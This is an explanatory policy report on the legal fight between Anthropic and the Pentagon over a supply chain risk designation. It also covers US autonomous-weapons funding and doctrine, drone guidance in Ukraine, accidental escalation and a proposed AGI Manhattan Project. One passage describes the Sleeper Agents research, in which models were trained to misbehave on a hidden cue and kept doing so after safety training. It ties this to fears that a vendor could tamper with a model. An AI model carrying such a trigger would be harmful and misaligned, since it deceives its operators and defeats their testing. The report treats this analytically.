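| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Under the split rulings in spring, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts, and military contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work. Contractors could still use it for other customers, and civilian agencies could use it too, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained at the time. In July the Pentagon ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products, but it suspended that order in August.

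In August, Judge Lin ruled against the government on nearly every issue. The easiest was Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it. She rejected the designation under the 2010 law partly on procedural grounds. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The assessment was four pages long and dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The file did not discuss any less intrusive measure.

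The government also changed its account of the danger. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. The company showed that it could do neither, because a model on the Pentagon's systems is a fixed file that Anthropic cannot access. A week later Michael's concern was instead that Anthropic might tamper with the next version before delivering it.

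This second fear has some technical basis. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The Pentagon tests every new version of Claude, but a test can miss a cue that nobody thinks to try. But the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded to the federal court for the Northern District of California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". Its remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic in particular.

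Lin concluded that this distrust came from what Anthropic had said in public, and that the government had punished the company for protected speech. The timing alone doesn't show this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a rejection of the Pentagon's terms, and the punishment that followed could have been a response to either. Michael's memo is better evidence, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The two limits had been in the contract for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern.

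A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the majority also found no breach of the Constitution. This finding directly conflicts with Lin's ruling, and the difference between the two laws can't fully explain the conflict.

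The judges also disagreed about how closely to examine a military judgement. When the same panel refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime. Anthropic expected greater harm. If every measure took effect, it estimated that it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

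The hardest legal issue is whether a company "manipulates" a product by openly designing it to refuse certain jobs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought it does not. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, summarises her view that Congress was concerned with hostile states, not with contractors that openly enforce their own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

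The words "any person" help the Pentagon, since they plainly cover an American company with no foreign ties. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts usually read a general phrase in light of the examples before it. The majority's reading would also let the Pentagon designate any AI developer after a disagreement, since every developer shapes what its models will and will not do. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

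### Can a product be both indispensable and dangerous?

At the meeting of 24 February, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security or as a threat to it. In the abstract, a supplier can be both, although Lin and many of the company's supporters saw a contradiction. A supplier's power to do harm grows with the customer's dependence. For years the United States launched military satellites on rockets with Russian engines, which were dangerous because they were indispensable and Moscow could stop selling them.

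The objection applies much more strongly to what the Pentagon did. Forcing a supplier to keep working makes sense as a safeguard against its leaving, but very little sense if the fear is that it will secretly corrupt the product, since a resentful supplier has more reason to do so. The case against the six-month handover is less clear. Continuing to use a version the Pentagon had already tested is consistent with worrying about the next version, but not with Michael's original warning that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

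Two other facts are harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and according to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The Pentagon's lawyers were meanwhile describing new Anthropic models as the danger.

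A defender of the Pentagon could say that the NSA is unusually well equipped to check software, and that looking for flaws in code differs from directing weapons. If so, the Pentagon could have managed the risk separately for each use, and the 2010 law required it to consider that kind of lesser measure.

Claude also turned out to be replaceable. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the replacements perform. But if the Pentagon could mostly replace Claude in about six months, Claude was probably never essential enough to justify compelling Anthropic to supply it.

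### Who decides on lawful use

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders, and the officials who answer to them, decide how the country fights, within the law. This argument does not depend on sabotage. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and contrasted the commander-in-chief with "unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, makes the case more carefully. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

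There are practical reasons to take the Pentagon's objection to suppliers' restrictions seriously. A company does not know what a commander knows, and often isn't allowed to because the information is secret. If each supplier set its own prohibitions, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested the Pentagon phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but no armed force would want to depend on such a call in an emergency.

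Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. An unnamed executive had once asked another contractor about Claude's part in one, but Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that operation. In his account, Anthropic was describing what its product could safely do and declining to sell it for two purposes. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

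A developer can block a military use by refusing to sell only if the Pentagon cannot buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If all the leading developers refused the same uses, their terms would amount to a national policy that nobody had voted for. In 2026, however, Anthropic's competitors agreed to the terms the Pentagon wanted.

The Pentagon's argument also relies too heavily on the word "lawful." The laws of war bind American forces, but no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main domestic limits are in Pentagon policy, which the secretary can change, so a Pentagon promise to stay within them is partly a promise to follow its own rules. On surveillance, agencies can buy large amounts of data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes that data much easier to combine. Congress could close both gaps. That is a fair objection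 to Anthropic's position, because such matters are better settled by a legislature than in a sales contract. It is an equally fair objection to officials who speak as though only the executive branch were elected.

By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could drop Anthropic whenever it liked, and Anthropic never disputed this. Democratic control of the armed forces is a good reason to end a contract with a company that will not accept the terms, but not to forbid thousands of other companies to deal with that company or to call it a potential saboteur.

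In June 2026 a presidential memorandum addressed the government's fear of an embedded supplier more directly. It barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying, without prior approval, a model that the armed forces depend on. A similar clause in Anthropic's contract would have addressed most of what Michael said he feared, including the tampered update, and the Pentagon could have asked for one before it used the supply chain laws.

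### The position in December 2026

Lin's judgment against the designation under the 2010 law stands for now, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The designation under the 2018 law is in force, so Anthropic remains excluded from ordinary Pentagon work, while civilian agencies can use its models.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The judges had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from. Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's contracts, since no court has ordered the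 Pentagon to buy Claude.

Other companies have meanwhile seen the risk of a dispute with the Pentagon. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared being treated the same way without any findings or a hearing. In the D.C. Circuit, 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google did too, but they signed as individuals and their companies did not join them.

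### The June withdrawal order and early access to new models

The Pentagon can end only its own business with Anthropic and that of its contractors, but the Commerce Department can make a model unavailable to everyone. On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let the company restore them on 1 July. Constantin mentions that developers in India lost access overnight.

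Export law can have this effect because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when the foreigner is in the United States. A company that sells online access to customers in dozens of countries often doesn't know their nationality, so it can't easily comply by turning away a few of them. Controls designed for physical goods crossing a border can therefore, in effect, shut down an online model.

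The same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the country now has a licensing requirement in practice. It cites the withdrawal order and the first release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited at the government's request.

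There is a good case for early access. A model that can find flaws in widely used software could do great damage in the wrong hands, and a month's warning would give the government time to test the model and repair the most important systems. That month would also give the NSA and the armed forces the first look at a new means of attack. Rules that outsiders can't read determine which use takes priority. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

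A company can decline to take part, but it now knows that the Commerce Department can pull a model from the market within a day. When Anthropic faced its choice in February, it could plan for the loss of a military contract. Now a developer that offends the government shortly before a major release could lose its income from every customer at once, and no published standard sets out what it would have to do to get the model back on the market.

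## The money and organisation behind autonomous weapons

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon has a separate office for autonomous warfare, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). In spring 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year. The request is weaker evidence of an arms race than people often take it to be, because the figure combines many older programmes and, by late November, Congress seemed unlikely to provide more than a small part of it.

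### From Replicator to DAWG

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years. She presented it as a way to counter China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. According to press reports, the armed forces had received hundreds of the drones by the deadline.

The Defense One commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* gives several reasons for the shortfall. Many of the systems companies offered were unfinished or purely conceptual. The drones the Pentagon chose had persistent technical faults and cost too much to make in large numbers. Nobody supplied software that could direct a swarm of different models. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so officials kept moving money from other programmes, and Congress lost patience.

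The Pentagon folded Replicator into DAWG in late 2025. (The Senate's appropriators and some reporters call it the Defense Autonomous *Working* Group.) The new group emphasises software more. For example, the Pentagon has picked Shield AI, an American company, to install its piloting program in a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. A program that runs on any cheap airframe can stay in use after the airframe is obsolete, which matters if Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, is right that drones now evolve within weeks.

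The rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion is about 24,000 per cent, but the two figures cover different things. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the 2027 request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. By that measure, the increase is about fourfold. DAWG would also have had up to five years to spend most of the money. Spread evenly over five years, the money comes to less than $11 billion a year, although the Pentagon kept the option of spending it in two years and would probably have asked for more in the meantime.

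### What Congress did with the request

The administration put only $1 billion of DAWG's money in the ordinary defence budget. It sought the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Congress had never used reconciliation for defence appropriations before 2025. The 2027 request relied on it for $350 billion of a $1.5 trillion total.

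By August 2026 no defence committee had taken up the $350 billion. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) lists DAWG first among the programmes that stood to lose. In June, House appropriators had approved only the $1 billion in the ordinary budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* confirms that figure.

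The Senate Appropriations Committee was more generous in November. Its *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the armed services. If this comes on top of the original $1 billion, the total would be about 7 per cent of the request, but almost 18 times what DAWG received in 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to funding drones with a single large payment, though not to the drones themselves. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies build factories when they expect orders every year, and that a one-time payment doesn't lead them to expect that. The committee adds that almost a year after Congress approved the Pentagon's 2025 reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

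Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any smaller bill would have to repair the damage operations in Venezuela and Iran had done to the defence budget. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, also thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation. Almost two months into the fiscal year, the 2027 defence budget was still unsettled. The war in Iran seems to have hurt DAWG's chances of funding by using up missiles that Congress then wanted to replace.

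Chinese officials could read in the spring that the United States wanted to spend $54.6 billion on autonomous warfare. The money was not provided, but foreign governments had to start planning long before they could know that, and any programme China began in response may continue.

### The January 2026 strategy and the new command

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the source of the "any lawful use" rule that Anthropic rejected, presents military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and that the faster side will win. It instructs officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which means AI that does not quite do what its makers intended. Brundage has warned that competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. That is usually a temptation, but here officials have been instructed to accept the risk.

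The strategy covers much more than drones. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Agent Network is closer to an AGI-enabled weapon than anything DAWG is buying.

Hegseth has also been building a permanent organisation. In April he said the Pentagon would create a subordinate command for autonomous warfare, and Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a full combatant command under a four-star general. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* reports that Ukraine's separate drone force partly inspired the idea, and that the proposal would allow the command but not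 require it.

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment as well as use it. The Pentagon wants the command to exist by 1 October 2027 but needs Congress to pass a law first. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test the arrangement by putting engineers and entrepreneurs in direct contact with front-line units. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own component and that the services are creating careers for specialists in autonomy.

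The command may matter more than the failed budget request. Replicator had no permanent staff or budget, so the Pentagon could easily dissolve it. A command with a four-star general and thousands of people whose promotions depend on it will ask for money every year, whatever China does. In Richardson's terms, part of what began as a reaction to rivals (*k*) becomes a fixed demand (*g*).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

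The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by the operator's role and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most weapons that choose their own targets, senior officials must approve the project before development begins and again before any unit receives the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

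Nobody has defined "appropriate levels", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of the resulting problem. An officer sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether the officer or the software has selected the targets.

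Often, only policy keeps a person in control of a weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, says its Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves under one operator's supervision. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decided whether to strike, but new orders could remove that step without any change to the drone. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon is working on projects that might qualify, including armed jet skis.

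Defense One's commentary on DAWG exaggerates in calling human approval of every target a "mathematical impossibility" when thousands of drones attack at once. If checking a target takes 30 seconds, one operator would need more than eight hours to check a thousand, but a hundred operators could do it in five minutes. The difficulty is that they would need a hundred working video links, and one purpose of autonomy is to make both the operators and the links unnecessary.

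In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee responded by trying to write the directive's main principle into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Under the committee's bill, people would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how each weapon chose its targets and a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon.

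### Jamming, and how drones in Ukraine get round it

The war in Ukraine has done more than any strategy paper to make autonomy attractive. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and both the video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. The link is weakest just before impact, because the drone drops low behind trees and buildings and approaches the target's own jammers. Terminal guidance, the most common form of autonomy in the war, takes over for this last stretch:

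1. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen while the link still works.
2. A small computer on the drone stores the pattern of pixels that makes up the target.
3. It looks for the same pattern in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on and hits whatever it was tracking.

Kateryna Bondar, in a March 2025 study for CSIS, reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. The figures come largely from Ukrainian developers and soldiers, who were not running a controlled trial, and conditions vary a great deal along the front. But even a much smaller improvement would change how many drones an attacker needs. If each drone hits with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is

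1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 90 per cent chance of a hit, an attacker needs 15 drones when *p* is 0.15 and only two when it is 0.75. (This treats the attempts as independent. A jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second too, so the unguided drones would do even worse.)

Guidance kits sometimes save little money. In 2025 the Pentagon paid about $50 million for 33,000 kits for Ukraine, or roughly $1,500 each. Adding a kit at that price to a $500 drone lowers the average cost of a hit only from about $3,300 to $2,700. Ukrainian firms sell simpler modules for much less. The more important saving is in skilled pilots, since a hit now takes one or two flights instead of many.

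Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to the pilot, so it is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, were also semi-autonomous, because their operators picked the targets. The drones could keep flying towards those targets after losing the signal. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, may be more autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence says it can search for targets, choose one and attack without any link to an operator. The Ukrainians have wreckage to examine, but the electronics alone can't show how often Russian units let the drone choose its target.

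Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, and Ukraine followed. The fibre carries the pilot's signals, so jammers can't block them. It limits the drone's range, adds weight and sometimes snags, but the pilot can stay in control until impact. Better fibre would therefore remove much of the demand for autonomy if jamming were the only reason for it.

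### Other reasons armed forces want autonomy

Some attacks are too fast for people to respond to. A ship's radar can't see a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon, less than 30 kilometres away. If the missile travels at twice the speed of sound or more, the crew has about 40 seconds at most. American ships have carried Phalanx guns, which can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, since 1980. Defence against large groups of drones raises the same problem. Attackers have a weaker case for machine speed, because they usually choose when to strike and can take time to check a target.

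Cheap drones also let an army attack in numbers that expensive defences can't match. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that in the war with Iran, drones costing $100,000 destroyed radars worth millions. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, promises in *Autonomous Warfare* to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass". Its Drone Dominance Program planned to buy about 340,000 small attack drones in four rounds, with the price of each falling from $5,000 to $2,300. Total output would grow more than elevenfold after the first round, so the plan assumes that the price falls by about 20 per cent each time total output doubles, which is at the lower end of Tilton's range for early chips. Most of these drones need pilots, and an army that buys hundreds of thousands of drones soon runs short of people to fly them.

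Ukraine has far fewer potential soldiers than Russia, and both armies lose people faster than they can train replacements. The Defense Innovation Unit says it wants to send machines into danger in place of American troops. Remote control already provides most of this protection by keeping the pilot out of the trench. Autonomy adds to it when one person can direct ten drones. Saving soldiers' lives is the most sympathetic of these motives, but some critics argue that a government that expects few casualties may be more willing to start a war.

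Fear of a rival's lead is harder to separate from the other motives. Hicks named China when she launched Replicator. Whitney talked about Ukraine when defending the 2027 request, and Hegseth did the same when he announced the new command. An army that watches cheap drones destroy tanks and radars has a good reason to buy some even if no rival is ahead. So the Pentagon is buying drones both because it has seen them work and to respond to an opponent, and nobody outside it can say how much each motive contributes.

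Companies that sell autonomous systems have a commercial interest in all these arguments. In his September speech, Hegseth also introduced Project Meridian, which will advise on the technologies the armed forces need for future wars. Its co-directors are Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI sells AI, Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Two of the three could profit from the project's conclusions, though the Pentagon can hardly plan for new technology without consulting people who make it. The Strategic Computing Initiative shows how easily officials and suppliers can use a rival to sell a programme. Just Security adds that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a buyer may get less autonomy than advertised.

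### China and the smaller powers

China has demonstrated many drone swarms in public. CETC, a state-owned electronics group, flew 67 drones together in November 2016. The Pentagon revealed a test with 103 in January 2017, and CETC flew 119 that June. State television has since shown one soldier supervising about 200. In December 2025 China also first flew the Jiu Tian, a large drone designed to release many small ones in flight. Such displays suggest that each country is watching the other's record. They are weak evidence of how the swarms would perform in combat, because nobody was jamming the drones or shooting at them.

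Purchase records are better evidence. A team at Georgetown University counted only 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's records for 2020. A later team there collected 2,857 notices of the military's AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. Big state-owned arms groups were still the leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts were companies with no declared state ownership. Military-civil fusion therefore seems to be achieving some of what Xi wanted. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that a tender from late 2024 was for robot dogs that would scout in packs.

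Like the 2020 records, these leave out secret purchases, and a tender indicates what an army wants, which may differ greatly from what it gets. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have not been able to learn in combat which of these systems work, as Russian and Ukrainian forces do every week.

China is strongest in manufacturing. Its factories make most of the world's small drones and most of the cheap motors, batteries and magnets that go into them, and both sides in Ukraine have relied on these parts. The United States is trying to build hundreds of thousands of drones without Chinese parts, which will test whether other countries can make the parts at a similar price.

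Smaller states took up autonomous weapons early because it costs little to start. Israel has sold loitering munitions such as the Harpy for decades, and Azerbaijan used a later Israeli model, the Harop, against Armenian air defences in 2020. Iran's Shahed drones, which mostly fly to fixed coordinates and need little AI, have spread to Russia and to armed groups in the Middle East.

Turkey's Kargu-2 drone may have been the first autonomous weapon to attack people. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Libyan government forces had used Kargu-2s against retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. The maker, STM, says that an operator controls every strike. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone while doing so. The case has remained unresolved for years, which suggests that a treaty banning such weapons would be hard to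 enforce.

### Which chips these weapons need

None of the drones described so far needs general AI. *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare* (Chastain, 2026) quotes an official claim that "cheap compute, super intelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" have spread low-cost precision weapons. Cheap compute and advanced manufacturing have done so, but superintelligence has only if the term is used as broadly as the administration uses it.

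Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export controls, clearly shows the gap between a drone's computer and a data centre.

| Task | Software | Example of a suitable chip | TPP of one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a target that a pilot has marked | Image tracker | NXP i.MX 8M Plus | about 18 |
| Find and recognise targets without a pilot | Small vision model | Nvidia Jetson Orin NX | about 400 |
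| Plan a campaign or write software for a cyberattack | Large general model | Nvidia H100, usually many together | 15,824 |

The drone chips score far below the main American threshold of 4,800, so those controls don't cover them. Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin on a Chinese-made board inside the V2U. Sanctions forbid selling such parts to Russia, but dealers worldwide stock them for robots and cameras, and smugglers can carry dozens in a suitcase. SMIC could also make chips of this class with its existing processes. Developers do need data-centre chips to train a vision model, but only a handful.

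General models can be used further up the chain of command. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. A large model can interpret the order and divide up the work, while small programs on the drones handle flying and aiming. Scale AI, an American company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan an operation in several steps, test the plan and execute it. Such systems depend on frontier compute and could become much more valuable if general AI improves, so the races for AGI and for drones, which have mostly stayed separate in Ukraine, could eventually merge.

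### How autonomous systems could escalate by accident

People who fear accidental war often compare it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Trading programs had reacted to each other's sales. In one 14-second stretch, high-speed traders passed 27,000 futures contracts back and forth but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Each program was doing roughly what its designers intended, but the combination was dangerous, and no one had designed or tested it.

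Two opposing defence systems could get into a similar loop. A patrol drone strays towards the other side, whose software classifies the approach as an attack and jams it. The first side's software treats the jamming as preparation for a strike and fires at the jammer. The other side shoots back. Suppose that each reply is *r* times as strong as the action that provoked it. After *n* replies, the fighting has grown by a factor of

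*r*ⁿ

If *r* is 1.2, the 25th reply is about 95 times the size of the first incident, and at two seconds per reply the exchange gets there in less than a minute. If *r* is 0.8, the incident has almost died out by then. Real systems run out of ammunition and don't respond in fixed proportions, but the calculation shows why speed matters so much. A colonel who can stop the exchange after two replies has only a small incident to deal with, but may be at war if the first report arrives after 25.

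The evidence for this danger is thin, because no two large autonomous forces have faced each other. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, human players used autonomous systems in a crisis in East Asia, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not wanted. One game with invented weapons can show that such an outcome is plausible but not how likely it is. However, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Machines may start more incidents, but leaders may also have less reason to retaliate when only a machine is lost.

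Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that engineers can test them and limit what they can do. A designer can confine a weapon to a small area, a short time and a single type of target, as with the radar-hunting Harpy. Phalanx guns have guarded ships for more than 40 years without starting a war. People also make terrible mistakes under pressure, as the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* did in 1988, when they mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

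This is a good argument for systems that protect one ship from missiles, but a weaker one for a swarm over disputed territory. A military can test its own software thoroughly, but *r* also depends on the opponent's software, which it can't obtain for testing. Even well-tested weapons fail in conditions that the tests left out. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq, which could identify and engage missiles automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. If drone software really changes every few weeks, tests also go out of date quickly. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2027 budget would cut the office that runs independent weapons tests by two-thirds, although the Senate committee wants that office to check autonomous systems.

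The Senate committee wants operators to be able to stop an autonomous weapon, which is the most obvious safeguard, but jamming makes it unreliable. Armies want autonomy largely so that a drone can keep fighting after it loses contact with its operator, and a drone that has lost contact can't receive an order to stop. Its designers can instead give it a timer and a boundary, so that it crashes or flies home after, say, ten minutes, or if it leaves a marked area. An army that wants to win will be tempted to extend both limits.

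## The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

Drones that find their own targets need little computing power and no general intelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a state programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. No such programme exists in December 2026, though the government has used the name for something less ambitious. The debate over the proposal is mostly about whether a race to AGI could make any country safer, even the winner.

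### What the Commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations in 2024 and listed the one on AGI first. Its chairman, Robin Cleveland (2024), said in an *Opening Statement* that the members had approved the whole report unanimously. In the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), they urge Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give items in the AI "ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act.

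The military buys too few chips for its priority to affect other buyers much. An AGI programme, however, would need the same processors and memory as the commercial AI companies, in similar quantities, and a DX rating would put its orders ahead of theirs. The law has limited reach over memory supplies, because only one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, Micron, is American. Even so, few proposals would give military needs more influence over what the chip industry makes and for whom.

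The recommendation sets no budget or deadline and does not address safety. Its definition of AGI shifts from systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains to systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The project would pay companies to speed up work they were already doing, whereas the wartime Manhattan Project made something that no private firm was trying to sell.

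### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people like the idea. He expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The commentary *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. That is a fair description of its scale, but Aschenbrenner says the state need not literally own the companies.

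Aschenbrenner favors a government project mostly because of what companies can't do. He argues that they can't stop Chinese spies from stealing a finished model, so an American lead would be worth little without state security. He also thinks no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. Competing companies can't easily slow down together when a safety test looks bad, he argues, whereas a single project could. He is not confident that the government would handle any of this well, and he points out that the atomic bomb project also started badly. Officials formed a uranium committee in 1939, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and did not begin in earnest until December 1941.

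His deadline has not passed, but so far the government has found ways to control AI companies without paying for AGI or taking responsibility for building it. It has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against one company, used export law to withdraw that company's models, and obtained early access to other companies' new models.

### The Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's committee

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national effort to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. It connects AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments. In July 2026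 the department chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Several federal agencies contribute, according to Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026).

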